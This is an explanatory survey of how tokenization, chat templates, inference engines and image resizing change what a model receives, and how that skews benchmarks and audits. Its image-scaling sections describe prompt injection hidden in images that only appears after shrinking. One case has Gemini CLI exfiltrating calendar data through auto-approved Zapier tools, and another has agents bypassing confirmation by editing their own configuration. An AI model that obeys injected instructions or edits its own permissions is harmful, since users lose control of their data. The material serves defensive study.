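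Hugging Face has since dropped the distinction. Its *Transformers v5* announced that the library would focus on the Rust tokenizers, with SentencePiece available if users select it. The release notes reproduced in *pypi transformers 5.0.0* list tokenization among the significant changes in the library's first major release in five years.

Having a single tokenizer per model prevents users from accidentally switching between two versions. But if a model was trained with a slow tokenizer that behaved differently, users may now get the mismatched version by default unless someone corrects the model's files.

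The new version also changed how the library builds a tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) explains that the redesign separates a tokenizer's design from its trained vocabulary, much as PyTorch separates a network's architecture from its weights. The separation makes tokenizers easier to inspect and to train from scratch, but it also means the library can combine the right vocabulary with the wrong design.

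ModelCloud.ai fixed an error of this kind in October 2026. Some models derived from Llama 3, including the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama series, name a tokenizer class that Transformers redirected to an older one. The older class built its own splitting rules, designed for earlier Llama models, instead of using those saved in tokenizer.json. As a result, every word lost the space in front of it, and "this is a test" reached the model as if it had been written "thisisatest". The error affected models loaded from a local folder.

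The changelog does not list the version of Transformers that introduced the error, so the redesign may not have caused it. It also records a July 2026 repair for Mistral-family models with faulty splitting patterns. These entries come from an outside developer who corrects the library's behavior. They show that such errors reached users, but not how many.

### Turning output back into tokens

Token lists can differ even when every program follows the same tokenization rules. A language model generates a list of tokens, software decodes it into text, and a later step may encode that text again. The new list can differ from the original because several lists can decode to the same text, but the tokenizer always produces the same one from that text.

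With the merge rules from the earlier example, the tokenizer always encodes "low" as "l" and "ow". But a model generates tokens one at a time according to their probabilities, without applying merge rules, so it can generate "lo" and then "w". Encoding the resulting text again gives "l" and "ow" instead of the original tokens.

Some token lists cannot be recovered from their decoded text. If a model generates only the first two bytes of a three-byte character, the decoder outputs a replacement symbol. Encoding that symbol gives the symbol's own tokens instead of the ones the model generated.

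The first kind of change makes no difference to someone reading an answer, but it matters in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in good answers more likely. The training program needs the tokens the model generated and their probabilities. If it receives only the text, it has to encode that text again and may train on different tokens.

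Suppose the model picked "lo" with a probability of 0.05, and the inference engine recorded that number. The training program encodes the text again, gets "l" as the first token instead, and calculates a probability of 0.6 for it. Many training methods divide the new probability by the recorded one to measure how much the model has changed since it gave the answer. Here the ratio is 0.6/0.05 = 12, although the model has not changed.

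PPO, a common training algorithm, limits the effect of large ratios only when the answer scored better than expected, in which case this token has no effect on the update. If the answer scored worse than expected, the factor of 12 applies in full, and training strongly pushes down the probability of a token that the model did not choose.

A training program can avoid the false ratio by calculating both probabilities from the newly encoded text. The ratio is then 1, but the program still rewards or penalizes "l" instead of "lo". If the second encoding has a different number of tokens, the recorded probabilities are also misaligned with the tokens that follow the difference.

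Agents make the problem more likely because each answer becomes part of the next request. If the software sends the conversation as text, the engine encodes the model's earlier answers again, and the model continues from a token list it did not produce. Chat templates can change the tokens further by rewriting earlier messages.

The direct remedy is to keep the generated tokens and pass them on without decoding them. The inference engine vLLM, for example, accepts token IDs instead of text. The software then has to join stored tokens to newly encoded text, which can create the same kind of error as the line break in fastokens.

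hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* shows such a case in Axolotl, a program for fine-tuning language models. Axolotl encoded the parts of a prompt separately and joined the tokens, because it had to mark which ones the model should learn from. Hugging Face's chat template joined the text first and encoded it afterward. The opening bracket of an instruction marker became token 518 with the first method and token 29,961 with the second. Both look like a bracket when decoded, but a model fine-tuned on one would receive the other in use.

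It is safer to join separately encoded pieces of text at special tokens, since many tokenizers encode the text on each side of them independently. Zhang and Cao found that this holds for all 26 of Qwen3's special tokens. They cut 610 chat transcripts at these tokens, encoded the parts separately and got the same tokens as from the full text every time. This works for a new message that follows a role marker, but not when software inserts text into the middle of a message, such as a tool's output within an unfinished answer.

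## Language-model benchmark scores across inference engines

Tokenizer errors are only one reason the same language model can get different benchmark scores in different software. An inference engine first turns the prompt into tokens. It then runs the model to calculate a probability for every possible next token and picks one according to its decoding settings. The engine appends that token and runs the model again, continuing until the answer is complete. Only tokenizing the prompt is preprocessing, but a difference in any step can change the score, and the score alone does not show which step caused the difference.

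### The same models in five engines

In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Pape, Evertz and Schönherr ran five open models in the engines vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's Transformers as the reference. The models had 4 to 30 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The benchmarks were GSM8K (math word problems), GPQA Diamond (science questions), SimpleQA Verified (facts) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

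The researchers ran every engine on the same type of graphics processor, used the same 16-bit number format, and sent one request at a time. They set each engine to choose the most probable token and averaged twelve runs. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of the six engines.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
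| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The largest of the twenty gaps is 16.6 points, between 78.47% with Transformers and 61.87% with Ollama, but the median is 3.3 points and six gaps are below one point.

On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model gave different final answers to 27% of the questions when run in Ollama and Transformers, more than the difference in scores would suggest. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token can change the rest of the answer. The share of harmful requests that got past the model's safety training also varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines.

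The models' ranking mostly stayed the same. The one reversal was on GPQA, where the DeepSeek model scored below Qwen3 4B with Transformers (33.33% vs. 35.86%) but above it with LMDeploy (35.86% vs. 35.35%). GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the LMDeploy lead is one question.

### How much came from the prompt

Pape and colleagues applied each model's chat template themselves so that every engine would get the same text, but two engines added a token that marks the beginning of a text. Ollama did this even in the mode that is supposed to pass prompts through unchanged, and LMDeploy did it for the DeepSeek model. The templates for these models already supply that token, so the models presumably received it twice.

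To find out what caused the gaps, the researchers changed one behavior at a time in three of the models. The table gives the effect of some of these changes on accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Model | Step affected | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, extra token removed | Llama 3.1 8B | preparing the prompt | +8.3 | +4.6 |
| Ollama, extra token removed | DeepSeek 7B | preparing the prompt | +7.4 | +2.0 |
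| LMDeploy, extra token removed | DeepSeek 7B | preparing the prompt | +4.7 | 0.0 |
| Ollama, repetition penalty off | Llama 3.1 8B | choosing tokens | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Ollama, repetition penalty off | DeepSeek 7B | choosing tokens | +11.7 | +1.5 |
| Ollama, prefix caching off | DeepSeek 7B | running the model | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| LMDeploy, tie-breaking changed | DeepSeek 7B | choosing tokens | +0.1 | −3.5 |

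By default, Ollama applies a mild repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to be generated again. The penalty probably lowers scores on mathematics benchmarks because a solution has to repeat numbers from the question and from its own earlier steps.

Removing the extra token alone recovered 7.4 points of the study's headline 16.6-point gap, and turning off the penalty alone recovered 11.7. These add up to more than the gap, so the two effects overlap. If correcting both closed the gap exactly, the preprocessing difference (the extra token) would account for less than half of it, between 4.9 and 7.4 points depending on which correction came first.

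Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. It scored 9.9 points lower on GSM8K with Ollama than with Transformers, and removing one token recovered 8.3 of those points.

Qwen3 4B does not have this problem because its template does not use a beginning token. Its scores still varied across engines by 4.1 points on GPQA and 3.2 on LiveCodeBench. Turning off Ollama's penalty did not change the model's accuracy on GPQA, so the likely cause there is the way each engine runs the model. The researchers did not repeat that test on LiveCodeBench.

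Benchmark scores differ across inference engines because the engines are built for speed. Prefix caching reuses saved results for the start of a prompt, which changes the order in which an engine adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Engines also use their own kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. When two tokens have the same score, PyTorch picks the one with the lower ID, while LMDeploy's kernel picks whichever finishes first.

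Correcting the extra token never lowered a score in these tests, but changes to caching and kernels moved scores in both directions. On GSM8K, these caching and kernel changes shifted accuracy by about one point at most. The largest effects on GPQA were 3.5 points, or seven questions, so they are poor evidence that one setting is better than another.

Two programs can produce different output from identical tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that an inference engine and a training program calculated for the same tokens with the same weights. Most were nearly equal, but in one sentence the engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

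Such differences matter in reinforcement learning even when the software never re-encodes the text. In one experiment, a model trained with vLLM improved at first, but its average reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With an engine that matched the training program bit for bit, the reward reached 0.753.

### The Gemma 3 failure

An engine can also run the wrong calculation. When developers served Google's Gemma 3 with vLLM, its accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark was nearly 30% lower than with Transformers, and vLLM gave no warning. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the output. One question was about the total cost of two subs at $7.50 each, two bags of chips at $1.50 each and two cookies at $1.00 each, plus a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. With Transformers, the model added 15, 3 and 2 and reached the correct total of $29. With vLLM, it calculated the same three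 amounts but then added 15, 15 and 15 and answered $100.

The cause was in how vLLM applied attention, not in preprocessing. Gemma 3 uses sliding-window attention in five of every six layers, so each token in those layers can draw only on a limited number of tokens before it. The remaining layers have no such limit. vLLM applied the window to every layer, so the model lost direct access to text before the window. According to Gu and colleagues, the developers took three months to find the error.

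A later problem with the same model in the same engine did come from the prompt. Users reported that Gemma 3 had become less accurate on GSM8K, and Gu and colleagues traced the loss to a missing beginning token. This is the opposite of Ollama's error, but it produces the same symptom as the sliding-window bug. Comparing the token lists first would have distinguished the two bugs, since the lists differ only in the missing-token case.

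Gu and colleagues also classified the causes of 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. About 31% were in the engine's general logic, 26% in the code or settings for a particular model, 24% in kernels and 19% in numerical precision. The model-specific group includes wrong chat templates as well as mistakes in the model's architecture. Prompt errors therefore seem to be a minority, although the sample includes only errors that someone noticed, reported and fixed.

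### When the evaluator and the engine use different tokenizers

Some benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to given answers instead of having it generate text. A HellaSwag question gives the start of a passage and four possible endings, and the evaluation program checks which ending has the highest probability under the model. The program multiplies the probabilities of the ending's tokens or, to avoid very small numbers, adds their logarithms. If an ending has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the sum of the natural logarithms is about −4.6.

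This method can involve two tokenizers, because the evaluation program may encode the endings itself and have the engine score the resulting tokens. NVIDIA's *Tokenizer Alignment*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software, warns that if the two tokenizers differ, "the model scores the wrong token ids" and the result is meaningless.

Suppose token 500 is "Paris" in the evaluation program's vocabulary and "seven" in the model's. To get the probability of "Paris", the program requests the probability of token 500, and the engine returns the probability of "seven". Both vocabularies contain a token 500, so neither program reports an error. The evaluation still selects one of the four endings for every question. If its choices are unrelated to the text, about a quarter of them will be correct, and the model will look weak.

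A smaller mismatch could be harder to notice. If the two tokenizers share a vocabulary but split numbers differently, the model will receive an unfamiliar sequence only in endings that contain long numbers. It may give those endings a lower probability than it would with the correct tokenizer, while the rest of the benchmark works normally.

Chat benchmarks avoid this risk when the evaluation program sends text and the engine encodes it, but they then depend on the engine using the right chat template.

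### Chat templates

Developers have trained chat models on many formats. Some formats put "User:" before a message, some enclose it in bracketed tags, and others use special tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B mark the speakers differently even though both derive from Mistral 7B.

Hugging Face introduced chat templates to keep each model's chat format together with the model. According to its announcement, *Chat Templates* (2023), users previously had to find the format in the model's description, if it was there at all, and write code to reproduce it. For some model families, the Transformers library applied one fixed format to every model. The announcement calls a wrong format a "silent error" because the program runs normally but the model performs much worse. According to the announcement, it was too late to adopt a single standard format because important models had already been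 trained on different ones.

Transformers saves and loads the chat template with the tokenizer, which removes much of the guesswork, but the template can still contain an error, or other software can mishandle its output.

The template itself may have been wrong for InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images. In the vLLM forum thread *Using InternVL3 to perform OCR tasks yields worse results in vLLM*, a user reported that the model was much worse at reading text in images with vLLM than with LMDeploy. The forum's automated assistant replied that an incorrect template in the model's tokenizer settings had caused an earlier loss of accuracy, and that the model's developers had since corrected the template.

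InternVL's deployment instructions have LMDeploy users select a template by name, so LMDeploy would not need the one in the faulty settings. This may be why only one engine would be affected. The faulty template may explain the earlier reports, but it does not explain the forum user's, because that user had already downloaded the corrected template and still saw the difference.

Ollama's extra token is an example of the other kind of error, where the template is correct but the software adds to the template's output. Hugging Face's current documentation, *Chat templates*, warns that tokenizers can cause the same duplication. It recommends applying the template and encoding the text in one step, or telling the tokenizer not to add special tokens.

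Many templates can end the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. An evaluation program could then mark the answer wrong even if the model can produce the correct one.

### The 2023 dispute over MMLU scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there than in Meta's paper. The disputed benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three implementations of the test: the original code from Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's Harness, which the leaderboard used.

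The original implementation, HELM and the Harness used slightly different prompts. The original and HELM began with a sentence naming the subject, which the Harness left out. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before the question, and the Harness also put "Choices:" before the answers. All three gave the model five solved examples first.

The scoring methods differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM had the model generate its answer, so if the most probable token was an unrelated word, the answer was marked wrong even if the correct letter ranked above the other three. The Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

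| Model | Original (%) | HELM (%) | Harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B scored about 15 percentage points lower with the Harness, which the article describes as a 30% difference, relative to the lower score. Falcon 40B ranked first with the Harness but behind both of the larger LLaMA models with the other two programs. But the weakest models scored higher with the Harness. GPT-NeoX 20B rose from 26.2%, barely better than guessing, to 33.3%.

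Most of this difference probably did not come from preprocessing either. The original code and HELM used slightly different prompts and different scoring methods, but their results differed by at most 2.4 points on each of the eight models tested. The Harness's results differed from both mainly because it scored the full text of each answer.

Tokenization contributed, though nobody published a measurement of its effect alone. In a discussion on the leaderboard's site, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that the Harness had encoded the question and the answer incorrectly for LLaMA models. The user estimated that a later version would raise LLaMA models' scores by about 5 points on average, and that LLaMA 65B would reach 63.7%. The Harness's contributors also changed its MMLU evaluation to resemble the original one, so the recovery of LLaMA 65B's score can't be attributed to tokenization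 alone.

Hugging Face then updated the leaderboard with the corrected results. All three sets of scores had been called "MMLU", so readers could not tell from the name which program had produced a score.

### What evaluation tools record

Evaluation tools now record more of these choices. Hugging Face's article on the dispute lists the exact version of each program's code. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a new round of tests that used the same five examples per subject for every model, and the same prompts for every model except Claude. Stanford published all the raw prompts and predictions, so readers can see what text each model received and how it answered.

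NVIDIA's evaluation software has explicit settings for the tokenizer and the library that runs it. By default, it loads the tokenizer from the model's folder, which reduces the chance of a mismatch. The Open LLM Leaderboard had added chat templates by September 2024, according to an update to Towards Data Science's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024). Chat models tested before the change may have received prompts in a format they were not trained on. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

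Research papers often give less information. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search papers from five major conferences between 2023 and 2025, and identified 9,018 whose authors had run open models. About a quarter of these, 2,257, linked to no code, and only 36% of that group named the inference engine. Of the 6,098 papers that linked to a GitHub repository, 63% listed the required software.

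A complete list of software could show that a researcher used Ollama, but a reader would still have to know that the version used applied a repetition penalty by default. Pape and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the decoding settings and how the chat template was applied. For leaderboards, they suggest running a model in both a reference implementation and a fast engine, where possible, and publishing the difference.

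Ollama added the extra token after the researchers had prepared the text, so it would not have appeared in the raw prompts. To find it, a reader would need the list of token IDs that the model received.

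## Images whose content changes when they are shrunk

Most of the differences described so far arose by accident, but an attacker can also exploit one. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker alters a photograph so that it looks ordinary at full size but turns into a different picture when software shrinks it for a model. A person who opens the file might see a cat, while the classifier receives a picture of a dog and correctly labels it as a dog.

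### Pixels that the resizer ignores

The attack works because some resizing functions ignore most of the pixels in a large image. In the row of eight pixels, a fixed-width bilinear kernel used only half of them, so the others could have had any value without changing the result. In a two-dimensional image, the same reduction would use only a quarter of the pixels, and a larger reduction would use even fewer. The small picture therefore depends only on a minority of the pixels, which contribute little to what a person sees at full size.

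Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). They used it to cause obvious misclassifications in commercial image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though those services did not disclose how they resized images.

An image-scaling attack targets the resizing function and its output size rather than the model, so replacing or retraining the model does not stop it if the preprocessing stays the same. Other altered images, such as those from the face-privacy tools, are designed to mislead recognition networks and may not work on an unfamiliar one.

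*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) describes how image scaling can also conceal tampering with training data. Someone reviewing the full-size training images would not notice a pattern that appears only in the small copies the model learns from.

### Exposed libraries and settings

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained the attack as deliberate aliasing. They showed that two numbers limit how much of an image a resizing function can use, the width of its kernel and the factor by which it shrinks the image:

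share of pixels used ≤ (kernel width / reduction factor)²

The researchers then read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0 to find each kernel's width. For an image shrunk to one-eighth of its width and height, their formula gives the following upper limits.

| Resizing method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pixel | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 6.3% | 6.3% | 100% |
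| Bicubic | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Area | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters reach 100% because they antialias. Area resizing, which averages each block of pixels, does so in every library.

Users' exposure therefore depended partly on default settings. Caffe (an older machine-learning library that resized images with OpenCV), TensorFlow and PyTorch all defaulted to bilinear resizing. This left Caffe and TensorFlow users exposed, but PyTorch users were much safer because PyTorch used Pillow. When called directly, Pillow 6.0 defaulted to nearest-pixel resizing, the most exposed method, but Pillow has since made bicubic the default. By the same formula, torchvision's old default for tensors, which did not antialias, would also have been exposed, although Quiring and colleagues did not test it.

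In a test on 600 pairs of ImageNet photographs, the attack made the VGG19 classifier recognize the hidden picture with all three libraries. Its lowest success rate was 87%, with Pillow's bilinear filter.

Whether people could see the change depended on the library. The researchers showed altered images to 36 people and asked them what the pictures contained. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the images were shrunk more than fivefold. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters, they always noticed the hidden picture, because the attack had to change so much of the image. The participants were looking for several possible subjects in each image, so people who glance at a file before uploading it would probably miss more.

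### Hidden instructions in commercial products

The early attacks changed what a classifier recognized. Vision-language models can also read text in an image and may follow it as if the user had written it, which is called prompt injection. If the text appears only after the image shrinks, the user cannot notice it.

The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on commercial products in August 2025. Its article *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes successful attacks on Google's Gemini models through the command-line program Gemini CLI, the web interface, the programming interface and Vertex AI Studio, a tool for developers. The attacks also worked on Google Assistant on an Android phone and on Genspark, an AI service from another company.

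In the main demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI an image that looked harmless. The smaller version that reached the model contained a written instruction. The model followed it and used Zapier, a service that connects apps, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. Gemini CLI did not show the user the smaller image or ask for permission to send the data.

The model could act without permission because Trail of Bits had connected Zapier to Gemini CLI using the default configuration for Zapier's MCP server (MCP is a standard for giving models access to tools). That configuration set "trust" to true in Gemini CLI's settings file, which automatically approves every tool request.

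Trail of Bits' article includes no response from the companies. According to AllMind AI, which publishes summaries of market news, Google acknowledged the research but did not consider it a vulnerability in the product's default configuration, because the user has to disable a safeguard manually. Both accounts can be true if Trail of Bits means Zapier's default and Google means Gemini CLI's. A user who accepts Zapier's default may still not realize that it removes a safeguard in another program.

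The setting Google cited in its reply explains how the calendar data was sent out without approval, but not why Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image while the model received the smaller one. Changing a tool permission would not correct that mismatch.

Trail of Bits gives no success rates or numbers of attempts. Its demonstrations show that the attack can work on these products, but not how reliably.

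### How library differences help and hurt

An image made for one resizing function may fail on another, because even a small shift in the sampling grid changes which pixels the function uses. Trail of Bits lists alignment, antialiasing and library-specific bugs among the differences that affect an attack. Its researchers had to identify each product's resizing function and library before they could exploit that product.

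This variety makes mass attacks harder. Someone who posts an altered image online cannot expect it to work on every system that loads it, and a software update that changes a default could stop it from working. However, there are fewer resizing implementations than libraries. Caffe and MXNet both resize images with OpenCV, for example, so an image made for one could also work on the other if the resizing method and output size are the same.

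Variety provides much less protection against an attacker with a specific target. Quiring and colleagues note that the input sizes of well-known models are public and that common libraries offer only a few resizing functions, so an attacker can find the right one in a few attempts. Xiao and colleagues successfully attacked cloud services that hid these details. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) inferred preprocessing settings of deployed models from outside.

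Library differences can also remove a protection without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer tests a classifier with Pillow's bilinear filter and finds that any successful attack leaves obvious marks on the image. If the finished product uses OpenCV's bilinear filter instead, an attack may succeed without visible marks. Both filters have the same name, the program reports no error, and accuracy on ordinary photographs may fall by only about a percentage point.

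### Success rates in newer tests

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) tests an attack that keeps adjusting an image in response to the model's answers. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that do not adapt. The results section doesn't explain the lower figure for the adaptive attack or include any results for the non-adaptive ones.

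These success rates are weak evidence about image scaling. The experiment used one model and 20 images, and the paper describes no test of the altered images at full size. Success rates varied little between resizing functions, from 86% to 92%. Zeeshan and Satti take this as a sign that the attack works across preprocessing pipelines, but it could also mean that the altered images mislead the model whether or not they are shrunk.

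*Chameleon* calls the changes imperceptible, but it relies on a numerical measure instead of human viewers. The average change corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 21 to 23 decibels, where higher means more alike. Quiring and colleagues required more than 25 decibels for a strong match and counted an attack as failed below 15. The most heavily altered images in *Chameleon*, at about 13 and 14 decibels, fall below that 15-decibel limit.

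In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave each model 300 images with hidden text, once at 512 pixels a side and once after shrinking, a comparison that *Chameleon* lacks. They counted an attack as successful only if the model reported the text in the small version but not in the large one.

| Model | Success at 64 pixels (%) | Success at 128 pixels (%) |
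|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.33 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.33 | 7.0 |
| Average | 58.75 | 17.68 |

The average success rate fell to 6.85% at 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336. Zhao and colleagues describe the 64-pixel condition as a stress test and do not assume that deployed models shrink images that far. The high success rates therefore apply only to severe shrinking.

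These results also measure only whether a model can read the hidden text, because the prompt asked each model to describe the image and report any text it could see. When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages used by AI agents, Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a related harmful action in only 4.00%, compared with 2.33% in the baseline condition. GPT-4o detected the instruction in 30.33% of cases and took a related harmful action in 3.67%, compared with 1.67% in the baseline condition. If each percentage covers all 300 cases, harmful actions rose from 7 to 12 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o, increases too small to rule out chance.

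The success rate also depends on what counts as reporting the text, which another language model judged. In a separate test of defenses, 61.4% of 70 attack images succeeded under the main scoring rule and 15.7% under a stricter one. Zhao and colleagues define "hidden" only by the models' answers, so they do not claim that people would miss the text.

These images probably also work differently from the ones Xiao and colleagues made. The text has to survive a resizing function that blends neighboring pixels, so it must be in the broad shapes of the scene. At full size, fine detail distracts from those shapes, and shrinking removes the detail. This attack does not need a function that skips pixels, so the best-known defense may not stop it.

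### Changing the resizer

Antialiased resizing removes the original weakness because every pixel contributes to the result. Quiring and colleagues tested area resizing against attackers who adapted to it. The attackers could still make the classifier recognize the hidden picture every time, but only by overwriting most of the visible one. The average similarity to the original was at most 8.6 decibels. When the attackers chose the most suitable original for each hidden picture, the average rose to at most 16 decibels, but the hidden picture was visible in every case.

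The researchers also tried to attack Pillow's filters while limiting how much of the image they changed. None of the 120 attempts against the bilinear filter succeeded. One of the 120 against the bicubic filter did, and it left obvious traces.

Area resizing blocks the hidden picture but leaves some of the attacker's changes in the result, so the classifier may still choose a wrong label. Quiring and colleagues therefore designed a filter that runs before the resizer. It finds the pixels the resizer will use and replaces each one with the median of nearby unused pixels. This stopped every standard attack and restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of the altered images. Attackers who knew about the filter had to change the images so much that participants in a second viewing test usually noticed.

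*Decamouflage* (2020) objects that these defenses are incompatible with existing resizing algorithms and reduce image quality. The first objection is partly valid for defenses that replace the resizer, because a trained classifier can lose accuracy when its resizer changes. But the median filter runs before an existing resizer. It also had little effect on unaltered photographs, with correct results for 98.9% to 99.6% of them. However, a classifier can tolerate some lost detail, so these figures do not show whether a model could still read small print after filtering.

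The newer images are a more serious problem for this approach. In a test by Zhao and colleagues on 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defense and 67% of the time with area resizing, a median filter, or a blur. That would make sense if the text is in broad shapes, which averaging preserves. Antialiasing is still worth using against the older attack, but it can't guarantee that shrinking an image won't change its meaning. Trail of Bits also advises against relying on the choice of resizing function for security.

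### Limiting uploads and showing the processed image

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images, which should help against both kinds of attack. A fixed-width bilinear kernel can still use every pixel if an image shrinks only by half, and the hidden text in Zhao and colleagues' images rarely worked at 336 pixels. Nearest-pixel resizing would remain a risk because it skips pixels in any reduction.

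A strict limit on image dimensions would reject many ordinary uploads, because phone photographs are often several thousand pixels wide. An app could shrink them to fit, but an attack could then target the app's resizer, so the limit would protect users only if they saw the shrunken image. Some models also need small inputs of a fixed size, which is why Trail of Bits expects scaling attacks to be more effective on phones and edge devices.

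When a system has to shrink an image, Trail of Bits recommends always showing the user what the model will receive, even in command-line programs. This doesn't require knowing which attack or resizing function is involved, but the preview has to come from the same processed file that goes to the model. If a web page makes its own small copy with the browser's resizer, the user can see a harmless picture while the server's resizer produces the hidden one, because the two resizers work differently.

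A preview also helps only if someone looks at it. An agent that opens hundreds of web pages may process images that no person checks, and users who upload many photographs may stop looking at the previews. Trail of Bits did not test how often people notice an attack when shown a preview.

Software can make a similar comparison automatically. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report that their methods reliably detect attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker adapts to the detector, and perform well when only a small part changes. These methods target the older kind of attack.

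Against the newer kind of attack, Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, which has a model read each image at full size and in nine smaller versions. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text appears consistently only in the smaller versions. This lowered the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean images. After the researchers adapted the attack to ScaleGuard once, the detector still lowered its success rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on a separate set of 40 attack images. ScaleGuard needs ten readings per image, and the paper does not report how long they take. A detector also doesn't settle how to handle a rejected image, which is why Quiring and colleagues preferred prevention in 2020.

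### Asking before a tool acts

According to Trail of Bits, the strongest defense is a system design that limits the harm from any prompt injection. In particular, text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. In the calendar demonstration, a confirmation prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the system from emailing private data to an unknown address, even though the instruction was hidden. Confirmation works the same way for every resizing function and for instructions that arrive by other routes, such as a web page or a document.

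Users and software can turn confirmation off, which is its weakness. Confirming every action is tedious, so people have a reason to approve requests automatically, and Zapier's configuration approved them by default. Trail of Bits also notes that earlier attacks on coding agents bypassed confirmation by changing the agent's configuration. A confirmation system therefore has to prevent the agent from editing its own permissions, and each request has to show what data will be sent and where.

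User confirmation cannot prevent harm that does not involve a tool. A classifier that receives the wrong picture returns the wrong label with no confirmation step, and a model trained on tampered images learns from them before any user is involved. In those cases, protection has to come from the resizer, a filter or a detector.

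## Audits that do not see what the model receives

An AI audit is an independent check of a model or of its developer's claims about it. Auditors who test a model usually assume that the reviewer judges the same input the model received, that the tested pipeline is the one people use, and that the inspected files alone determine the model's behavior. Preprocessing can make any of these assumptions false without producing an error message.

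### Different images that become identical

Shrinking an image can also remove a detail that a person sees at full size, which is the opposite effect to an image-scaling attack.

Suppose a program shrinks two neighboring pixels to one by averaging them. Pixels of 100 and 100 become 100, and so do pixels of 50 and 150. A reviewer looking at the original pixels can see that only the first pair is equally bright, but the model receives 100 in both cases and cannot tell the pairs apart.

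Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Two pixels with 256 possible values each have 65,536 combinations, but the single output pixel has only 256 values, so an average of 256 combinations share each value. Most of the lost differences are too small to matter, but some can change the correct answer to a question. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, created pairs of images that have different correct answers but reach a vision-language model as identical tensors. In one pair, made from a mathematics problem, one image contains three marks and the other two.

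They also proved that no verifier can do better than chance on such a pair. A verifier is a model that judges whether a proposed reasoning step is correct. If the step is "there are three marks", it is correct for one image and wrong for the other. The verifier receives the same tensor and the same text both times, so it accepts the step with the same probability p. It is right with probability p on the first image and 1 − p on the second, and its average accuracy is

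(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2.

A verifier that accepts the step 90% of the time is therefore right 90% of the time on one image and 10% on the other, an average of 50%. Neither longer reasoning nor a vote over several attempts raises that average, because every attempt starts from the same tensor. Only new information from the image could help, such as a crop at higher resolution. If 10% of the pairs in a test are identical after preprocessing, the best possible accuracy on the whole test is 95%.

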